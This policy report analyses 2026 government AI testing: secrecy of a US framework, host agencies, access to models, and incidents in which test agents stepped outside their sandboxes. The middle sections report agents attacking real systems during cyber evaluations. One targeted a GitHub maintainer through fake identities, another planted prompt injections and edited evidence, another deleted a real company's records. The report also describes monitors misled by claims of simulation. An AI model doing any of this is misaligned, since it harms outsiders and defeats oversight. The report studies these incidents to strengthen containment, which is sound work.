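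The White House framework, by contrast, covers who reviews a model, for how long and under what protections. Those who defended withholding it cited national security and noted that it would change as technology develops. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute answered that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is sound, because an attacker gains little from knowing how many days a review lasts, and a government can publish a changing document in dated versions.

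Keeping the procedure secret also has drawbacks. Companies that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. For example, a security company that receives a model a month before its competitors, as a trusted partner, can build products on it first. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders could not learn the criteria, the partners or which companies the government had invited. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that by September, organisations of the left and the right had jointly asked for the framework's release.

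Test results are harder to classify one way or the other. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies themselves. Publication also exposes mistakes. The 2024 report on o1 gave two different scores for the same set of tasks, and readers could see the discrepancy because the institutes had published both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued more generally that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI results solely on trust in an institution.

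A published score could point criminals to an open-weight model or one with weak safeguards, but developers already advertise what their models can do, and private testers publish cyber scores. AISI addresses most of this concern by publishing its scores and the general design of the test while withholding the tasks that would help someone copy an attack. A government could also wait to publish a weakness until the developer has fixed it. If the finding itself reveals an intelligence source, neither measure helps, and officials have to limit who sees it.

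### Cyber agency or civilian institute

A cyber or intelligence agency has advantages as the host. It knows how capable attackers work, has secure buildings and cleared staff, and can directly warn the people defending government networks. Budd wanted CAISI to keep publishing, but he also praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and resources as "world-class".

But the NSA also has its own uses for a strong hacking model. The New York Times reported, according to Defense One, that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that both tests and uses a model may want to keep it from others for longer than public safety requires, or may be reluctant to press a supplier it depends on. Foreign developers may refuse to submit a model to an American signals-intelligence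 agency, and Ropes & Gray warned that this could split American developers from the rest.

The order partly addresses the concern about conflicting interests by requiring the NSA director to consult other officials, and the reported framework involves several offices in each review. But consultation is weaker than a veto, and all the officials named in the order serve the same administration.

A civilian institute can publish more easily, has less reason to want a model for its own operations, and is easier for outside researchers without security clearance to work with. CAISI's May agreements had largely dealt with the usual objection, that such an institute lacks secret knowledge, by allowing classified tests and bringing in experts from other agencies. Its political weakness is harder to fix. If the June reports are right, the White House silenced part of CAISI's work within a week of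 signing the order. Civilian status does not guarantee neutrality either, since NIST also asks CAISI to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

For a country building this capacity from scratch, the British division of labour is the better starting point. The NCSC contributes knowledge of attackers and turns results into advice, while AISI deals with developers and publishes findings. Separate institutions can disagree about what a result means or how urgent it is, so they need to agree in advance who briefs ministers. Putting the British test team inside the NCSC would probably not have helped in September, because the American request concerned sharing models with a foreign government, whichever agency received them.

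### What voluntary access is worth

Nearly all the evidence about unreleased models has come from access that developers gave voluntarily. Government testers have found jailbreaks that the companies then fixed, spending only staff time and computing. This gives developers a reason to keep cooperating, at least while the results are useful and the delay is short.

Testers can easily lose access to a model, as the events of 2026 show. A developer can leave a tester out, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, or the developer's home government can intervene. Even parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. Meanwhile, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court over the company's limits on military uses of its models. According to Chatham House, a national security directive of June 5 told agencies to end contracts with companies that limit how the government uses their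 technology. This makes such disputes more likely.

Testing a model after release is only a partial substitute for testing it beforehand. Anyone can buy access to a public model, usually with its safeguards in place. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so AISI could not simply buy access. The models that developers restrict most tightly are often those with the greatest cyber ability, so a tester that relies on voluntary access is likely to lack results for the models where they matter most. Officials should not take a missing evaluation as evidence that a model is harmless.

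A law could make access more dependable. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) published a bill in July with a section on enabling tests of frontier models before release, and the British government said in 2024 that it planned to establish AISI in law. Such a law works best in the country where the developer is based. If Britain required early access, an American company might comply, but it could also keep its newest models off the British market, and the US government could still forbid the transfer.

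Countries without a leading developer can reduce the risk through contracts and preparation. An agreement can specify which version the agency will receive, how many days it will have and how much notice the developer must give before ending access. It can also require the developer to disclose, where the law allows, that its own government has asked it to withhold a model. The agency should have its tests ready to run on the public version on the day it is released, and arrange to receive another government's findings when it cannot get the model itself. The other government must be allowed to share those findings, and under the June order American officials decide case by case who sees a classified assessment.

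## July to October 2026: test agents act against real people and systems

From July 25 to July 28, 2026, agents in an AISI cyber evaluation targeted real people and organisations over the live internet, as well as the simulated network they were supposed to attack. AISI discovered this while American officials were finishing their testing framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed test incidents of their own that summer.

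### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes an evaluation that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Across 122 runs, seven models searched for a flag hidden in the simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both choices were standard in its cyber testing.

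Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Claude Mythos 5, so the remaining run was GPT-5.6 Sol's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | 95% interval for the share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 11–35% |
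| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 1–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0–8% |

The intervals in the table are too narrow because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Mythos 5 still stands out despite the added uncertainty.

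In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing software. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants (prompt injection). Anthropic later called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

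The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. GitHub's rules also helped, because the site runs automated checks on a newcomer's contribution only after a maintainer approves them, as Red Sky Alliance pointed out. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. That finding leaves out the time and trust of people who had never agreed to take part. AISI acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

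AISI learned of the activity on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun as much as three days earlier. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

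### Open, breached and misconnected environments

AISI's agents took all 19 actions through a connection that AISI had deliberately provided, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented any of them. The institute found no attempt to break out of the sandbox or attack its internal systems.

The OpenAI case was a breach of an environment meant to stay sealed. According to Red Sky Alliance, OpenAI reported in July that a model under test had exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A rule against internet access would not have been enough, because the barrier enforcing it has to withstand a model that is good at finding flaws. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), cites an independent investigation of the case by METR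 and the research group Redwood Research. It also lists later OpenAI notices on two more incidents, one involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

In Anthropic's cases, somebody had connected the environment to the internet by mistake. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and none specified which systems were in scope.

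The four incidents involved different models and took different courses:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
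- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped once it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Anthropic found no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in these runs. AISI's incident involved both, which makes it more worrying in those respects, even though the Anthropic models got further into real systems.

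Meta's August statement concerned an outside company's cyber evaluation of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1. Red Sky Alliance attributes the exposure to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had also worked with AISI. This case therefore resembles Anthropic's. According to NBC News, Google said in September that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

### The causes AISI named

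AISI first pointed to the agents' persistence. They had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The prompt did encourage persistence. A reader comment on security writer Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* quoted the prompt's instruction not to give up and to try different methods and tools.

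Experiments on Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident also support this explanation. Researchers restarted the transcript near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action partly because it has already started it. But persistence cannot be the whole explanation, since the great majority of AISI's runs stayed within bounds under the same general conditions.

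A misconfigured task made matters worse. In a number of runs, the prompt wrongly led the agent to believe that it had to exceed the permitted scope to solve the challenge. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the error marked the intended entry point as off limits. In AISI's cheating study, published four days before the incident began, an agent facing an impossible task had similarly tried to reach the institute's own infrastructure. Some agents in the July incident took unsanctioned actions even with correct instructions, so fixing the prompt would probably have reduced the number of such runs without eliminating them.

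These incidents required open internet access. An agent that could download approved tools but not post to public websites could not have created GitHub accounts or written to GitHub users. Access alone was not enough to cause the incidents, and it does not explain why Mythos 5 acted so much more often than the other models. But it is the cause evaluators can most reliably remove, because they can do so without having to predict what a model will do.

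AISI also had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, which better explains why the activity lasted so long than why it started. Anthropic tested several monitors against its own incidents and found that new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to rule out real harm.

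Finally, AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit what they did online. The prompt identified which networks were in and out of scope but did not cover the public internet. Schneier concluded from the published prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. That is a fair reading of the wording, and it makes the people who wrote the prompt partly responsible. It explains the models' behaviour less convincingly, because in AISI's later experiments most models said, when asked directly, that attacking the maintainer was out of scope.

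Those experiments give an estimate of the effect of an explicit ban. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the most serious run from a summary of the work so far, adding 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 (12%, 95% interval 4% to 30%). A clear prohibition would have been easy to add and probably effective most of the time. At that rate, though, an evaluator with 43 runs could still expect about five to go wrong.

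### Did the agents know their targets were real?

Mythos 5 often described the people it was targeting as "personas" created for the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the incident was mainly a failure of the test environment. If it had good reason to know they were real, the incident was also a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers and users intend. In August, AISI said its evidence on this question was mixed.

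Anthropic changed its mind on the same question. Its July report described its incidents as closer to operational failures and largely accepted what the models said about being in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. It attributed the behaviour instead to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its plan, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task despite possible harm.

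The strongest support for biased reasoning is that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system when shown them in isolation, but rarely did so during the task. Anthropic showed each tool output from the PyPI incident, without the surrounding transcript, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

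Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the malicious package, it did so in almost none, although the evidence had not become more reassuring.

At one decision point, the researchers added signs that the environment was real. The share of attempts in which Mythos 5's output mentioned that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time.

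Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap in the AISI incident. They edited the summary in stages, adding evidence that the maintainer was real. After about four additions, when asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still carried on when they let it resume the task. Their measure counts preparing an attack as well as attempting one, so it overstates how often the model would have completed a harmful act.

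They also classified the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the year was in fact 2026. In others, it argued that a responsible exercise would never send it against a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. That argument is circular because it assumes that the exercise called for the attack.

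All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues took as a sign of motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and invalid reasons would tend to support the false conclusion even if the model had no motive. Their comparison between models is more persuasive, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models, which a general lack of ability cannot explain.

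Other findings count against the idea that Mythos 5 knew the truth and did not care. When Anthropic added a line stating that the model was connected to a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave only weak signs that what it wrote differed from its internal state.

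A single clear line stopped the upload in one incident, while 16 clarifications failed to stop the attack in the other. The tasks differed, but the position of the information may also have mattered. Anthropic placed its line in the output that the model had just received, whereas AISI added its clarifications to a long summary. Anthropic's test with the scope reminder also suggests that the effect of a warning fades within a few turns.

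The evidence best supports an explanation between sincere error and knowing attack. Mythos 5 had the information it needed and could interpret it correctly when asked, but it often did not act on that information during a long task. The same is partly true of other models. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more from Anthropic (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm a real person. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions remained clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so its size depends on the wording of the question.

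It is unclear why training would produce such a gap. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic, which can inspect the training data, found biased reasoning in some transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training progressed, which counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, though adding more training scenarios aimed at alignment reduced the problem.

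### Repeating the test in simulation

AISI could not tell from one bad run how common the behaviour was, and repeating the experiment on the live internet would have been irresponsible. It therefore wrote 100 scenarios and ran them in Petri, an auditing tool in which another language model simulates the environment's response to every command. Each scenario gave the model a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. With the cyber classifiers off, the evaluators recorded how far the model went towards a supply-chain attack on somebody outside the challenge.

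The table gives the results from Järviniemi and colleagues. The last column shows how often a model wrote in its reasoning that its tools' responses were fabricated, as they were in these tests.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping otherwise | Said tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
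| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

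Models can score zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it considered the attack wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles. A more capable model that held back for GPT-5.5's reason might overcome those obstacles and attack. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could take in.

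The low rates for the newest Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret. These models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work. The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's replication, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Agencies should not assume that a model with a rate near zero in one set of simulations will behave as well in other settings.

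AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and reported more unsanctioned activity than from either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). OpenAI said that its alignment evaluations found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The findings could both be correct, since a model can violate restrictions less often on average but more often during long hacking tasks. Astra also usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were invented, so it may have done things that it would avoid on a real network. AISI replied that the attacks still fell outside the model's instructions.

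Models sometimes state that they are in a simulation when they are not, so evaluators cannot dismiss bad behaviour just because a model has made that statement. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, and Mythos 5 made them while writing to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has mentioned the simulation.

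### Internet access as an acceptable risk

Before July, AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk in cyber tests. It expected the sandbox to protect its own systems, and alignment training to keep models from harming anyone else without being told. AISI says these configuration choices were common practice among evaluators.

The judgement was reasonable for earlier models. GPT-4o stalled near the start of The Last Ones, and an agent that stalls so early is unlikely to sustain a campaign against a real software project. By 2026 the best models could finish the whole range, and that skill made the open connection more dangerous. AISI admitted that it had not revisited its decision quickly enough.

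Most earlier warnings concerned what an agent might learn or reach from inside its sandbox. In March, the AI Security Institute published a benchmark for measuring whether agents could break out of their sandboxes. In April, it reported that an agent inside one had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history. In July, the agents harassed strangers without breaking out of the sandbox, using a connection that was part of the intended setup.

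By October, AISI (2026) had taken the stricter position that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Evaluators would have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. This rule influenced how AISI rebuilt its test systems that autumn.

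## August to December 2026: rebuilding the test environment

The AI Security Institute (AISI) released its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, a set of tools for containing agents, on August 7, 2025, almost a year before its own agents contacted strangers over the internet. The toolkit accompanies Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. AISI's sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to each evaluation's design, so that riskier tests get stronger isolation.

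Written questions need very little isolation, because the model can only produce text. A model that can run code needs a machine separate from the evaluator's own. A cyber range also needs a network joining the simulated computers, and the evaluator has to decide where that network ends. Isolating the machine does not isolate the network, so a strong sandbox can still have an open connection to the outside.

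According to AISI, all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls in July 2026, so the agents it was testing for hacking ability on cyber ranges had the freest connection.

Evaluators cannot match a sandbox's isolation to the risk just once, because a stronger model is a reason to reconsider the sandbox even if the test has not changed.

### What AISI changed before it resumed testing

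AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. It resumed most of its evaluation work about nine weeks later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1. Several AISI teams had worked on changes to the test environment with support from the NCSC, and had also revised how the institute makes decisions about risk during an evaluation.

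In August AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of evaluations, and a review of how it designed tests and their environments. It planned to build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges. By October it had gone further and removed internet access from cyber tests that use agents. This is blunter than a list of approved websites, but it does not require evaluators to predict how an agent might misuse each site. GitHub, for instance, is an ordinary place to find software, but the agents used it to approach real people.

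AISI now blocks outbound traffic at two independent layers, because one wrong setting can disable a single block. Anthropic's test agents had reached real companies through an unintended connection. If each layer had a wrong setting in one evaluation out of 50, and the errors were independent, both layers would fail together in one evaluation out of 2,500. But if both layers were configured from the same faulty template, they would fail together, and the second would add no protection.

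Agents still need software and reference material to attempt a realistic attack, so AISI now keeps both inside the test environment. This removes AISI's original reason for opening the connection, but somebody has to choose, check and update these resources.

AISI's new live monitoring can stop an action before the agent carries it out. This addresses the delay in July, when the agents began their unsanctioned activity on a Saturday and AISI's general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until the following Tuesday morning. Agents work through nights and weekends, so a monitor that only messages staff may be too slow.

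Blocking one step also wastes less work than ending the whole run. If a monitor wrongly flagged one step in 1,000, an attempt of 1,000 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A rule that ended the run at every alarm would stop most legitimate attempts of that length, and evaluators would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. When the monitor blocks only the step, the agent can try another approach and the evaluators can review the alarm afterwards. They would still want to end a run after a serious violation.

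AISI also states the permitted scope in the agents' instructions. In its later experiments, a clear prohibition stopped most attempts but not all, so the instruction cannot serve as the main protection. But it takes little effort to add, and it both reduces how often the other protections are needed and makes violations easier to recognise.

The checks before each run address the misconfigured prompts of July. AISI said in August that it would verify that tasks were correctly specified and that the intended route led to a solution. Such checks also improve the measurement, because failure on an impossible task gives no information about a model's ability.

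These protections address different failures. The table compares them with the three kinds of incident from the summer. The comparison is a judgement based on the published accounts.

| Protection | AISI: open connection | OpenAI: breached barrier | Anthropic: accidental connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access by design | Would have prevented the incident | Already intended | Already intended |
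| Second, independent block on traffic | Backup if the first block failed | Might have contained the agent | Would probably have prevented the incidents |
| Live monitoring that can stop a step | Would probably have shortened the incident | Might have limited the damage | Caught the behaviour in Anthropic's later tests |
| Explicit scope in the instructions | Would have made the actions less likely | Unclear | Would have made the actions less likely |

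A policy of no internet access would have been enough to prevent AISI's own incident. The second block and the live monitoring mainly guard against the kinds of failure that other developers had experienced and AISI had not yet. Preparing for these was sensible because an agent that would benefit from outside help may look for another way to get it once the connection is closed.

### What remained unfinished in October

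AISI described the work it had completed by October as a first phase, and it resumed most, but not all, of its evaluations. In August it had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and it planned an independent review by METR. AISI published nothing more about its security work in its other posts up to October 26. Its result for GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardest range, published on December 1, is the best public sign that it was again running demanding cyber tests on the strongest models.

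AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, argued that rapid progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI offered to work with developers and technical bodies such as CAISSI on shared practices that could later inform formal standards. It said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

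### The American guidance

Four days later CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices of their own. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) arranges them in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes a particular concern with unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Both government cyber evaluations and companies' own tests fit this description.

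The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act, so an attack caused by somebody else's hidden instructions belongs mainly in another category. The incident need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the organisation. An unauthorised payment or an unauthorised message to a stranger could qualify.

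The American definition covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones, so an agent that attacks a stranger could cause a control incident even if nobody had written a rule against it. This matters for cases like the July incident, in which AISI's prompt did not cover the public internet. If only explicit limits counted, an organisation with vague instructions would record fewer incidents than one with careful instructions.

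The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Near-misses help a test team find weak controls before anyone is harmed. NSA (2026), announcing the guidance, described control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A test team should use the full definition because it covers an agent that defeats an internal control but harms nobody, which the NSA's summary might not.

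#### Layered technical controls

NIST, NSA and CISA start from the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. They recommend restricting network access to a strict list of approved destinations where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise discarding infrastructure after one use and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. In AISI's incident, using separate machines had not been enough to keep the runs separate, because agents reused one another's accounts.

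Other recommendations closely match AISI's changes. Agents should receive instructions that clearly state the scope and any restrictions. The organisation should be able to quickly block, contain or end an agent's activity. It should also decide beforehand how to respond in defined situations, and enforce those responses automatically. The agencies pay special attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without supervision.

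They also tell security teams to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. In an ordinary network, a team with limited time may reasonably postpone fixing an obscure fault that few intruders would find, but a cyber evaluation exposes such faults to a capable and very persistent agent. AISI's trial on its own cloud platform had shown that this kind of search costs little.

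Evaluators can use the same ability to test the sandbox before they rely on it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before use, but would allow AI systems to do so only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. AISI's trial met that condition by using a staging copy, which another agency might have to build first.

#### Monitors and the people behind them

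Two of the ten practices deal with detection, and cover watching for unexpected activity and making sure that the monitors are accurate and secure. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want monitoring tools outside the test environment to check that a model does not gain tools or privileges it should not have. A separate monitor can keep working and keep its records when something goes wrong in the test environment. Johnson also describes a layered approach, in which teams assess the model, the software around it, the host machine and the wider network, each with its own protections.

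Johnson says the agencies caution against relying only on AI to watch and restrain other AI systems. The sentence he quotes in support is narrower. It is about having people as well as AI attack the controls before they are used. The broader warning is still sound. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because of the volume of data.

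People cannot read every step of every agent, so AI monitors will remain in use. Like the agents they watch, these monitors have to interpret text and can misjudge it, as one of Anthropic's monitors did. A network block does not interpret text, so it works the same way whatever the agent writes. Human reviewers are most useful for checking the few cases that the automatic systems flag and a sample of those they do not.

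#### Shutting down and starting again

Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to adopt shutdown policies that specify when to take a model or a test offline. They also want executives to be briefed on the relevant risks and to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Staff running a test often have a release date to meet, and a pause may cost the company money, so it helps if the same people are responsible for both the costs and the risk.

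An emergency stop at the weekend cannot wait for an executive, so it makes sense for automatic controls or the staff on duty to stop the activity at once, and for senior managers to decide on the restart. The agencies list verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work as a separate practice. AISI had followed much the same sequence after its own incident.

The guidance also encourages organisations to have independent external auditors examine their controls. Johnson considers it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests, but it is voluntary. The agencies list incident severity scores and the use of AI to attack the controls of critical systems as areas for future work. Without an agreed severity score, two organisations could follow the same practice and respond differently to the same incident.

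#### Similar advice from Australia

On November 12 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, gave similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance is for the senior leaders who authorise cyber capability tests as well as for technical teams. It focuses on tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced or disabled safeguards.

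The Australian agency advises testers to begin with threat modelling, working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and can be revoked by staff, so that any an agent obtains soon become useless. Testers should also rehearse the emergency shutdown, because staff who have never isolated a system may be slow to do it under pressure.

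It cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk. Three governments had reached much the same position within about six weeks. They were responding to the same few incidents and work closely together, so their conclusions were not independent.

### Realism and the safety of outsiders

A closed environment makes a test less realistic. A real attacker can look up documentation, download a tool, rent a server or write to one of the target's employees. An agent in a closed range can do only what the evaluators provide for, so its score may understate what the same model could do for a criminal. An open internet connection makes the score more realistic but puts people at risk who never agreed to take part in the test.

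The loss of realism weakens the evidence from failures much more than the evidence from successes, because a completed task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues. A model that completes a simulated attack without the internet does not need the internet for that attack, but one that fails may have lacked only a tool that any attacker could have downloaded.

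Closing the connection also prevents agents from inflating their scores by looking up published solutions online, which both CAISI and AISI had caught them doing. Some of the drop in a model's score after the connection closes could therefore be a correction. Transcripts can help separate this correction from the effect of losing access to ordinary software, since searching for a solution leaves a different record from searching for software.

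Local copies of online resources can restore most of the technical help that an attacker gets from the internet. Evaluators can find what is missing by reading failed attempts, adding the tools that agents reasonably requested and running the test again. This extends elicitation and carries the same risk of tuning the environment to the tasks used to score the model. The gap also grows unless somebody updates the copies, because a collection assembled in October will lack a tool published in November.

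Human targets are harder to replace. Attackers often get into real networks by deceiving an employee, but evaluators have no right to practise on strangers. Another language model can play the employee, as in the simulations that AISI used to study the July incident. This avoids harm to outsiders, but the agent may notice that the employee is simulated, as GPT-6 Astra usually did, and may then try harder or less hard than it would against a person. Testing on volunteers would be better, but each attempt would cost much more.

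The American guidance leaves room for a compromise in which the agent can reach a few approved destinations through a monitored gateway. This is reasonable for most tests. AISI's rule is the better default for an agent with strong hacking skills and its cyber safeguards disabled, because a mistake in the list of approved destinations could let the agent harm someone outside the test, and the evaluators can supply most of what it needs. Evaluators who still want a live connection should be able to say which result depends on it.

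The new environment also makes it harder to compare models over time. A model tested in the spring and another tested in the winter may score differently partly because of the connection. Evaluators can estimate the effect by rerunning an older model in the closed environment. Without a rerun, a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### The cost of secure testing

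The main drawback of AISI's changes was the time they took. Its highest-risk cyber evaluations stopped for about two months, during which developers released several important models. Even if Anthropic had given AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, AISI could not have run its full range of cyber tests before the model's release. The pause does not explain Anthropic's decision not to give early access, but both left Britain with less warning than usual.

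Anthropic restarted sooner than AISI. It resumed outside cyber testing of its unreleased models, with new safeguards, after about a month, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), which cites Reuters. The difference in time does not show that either set of changes was better, because Anthropic was reopening tests by outside parties while AISI was rebuilding the environment in which it tests many developers' models.

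Developers may also add their own checks before an evaluator can turn on an internet connection. A blog post by the security company Paubox, *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*, reports that OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access and what conditions should stop a test. Such checks could catch a choice that the evaluators have stopped questioning, as AISI had with its open connection. They would also give developers some influence over how their own models are tested, so an agency should settle the test conditions in its access agreement before a release is imminent.

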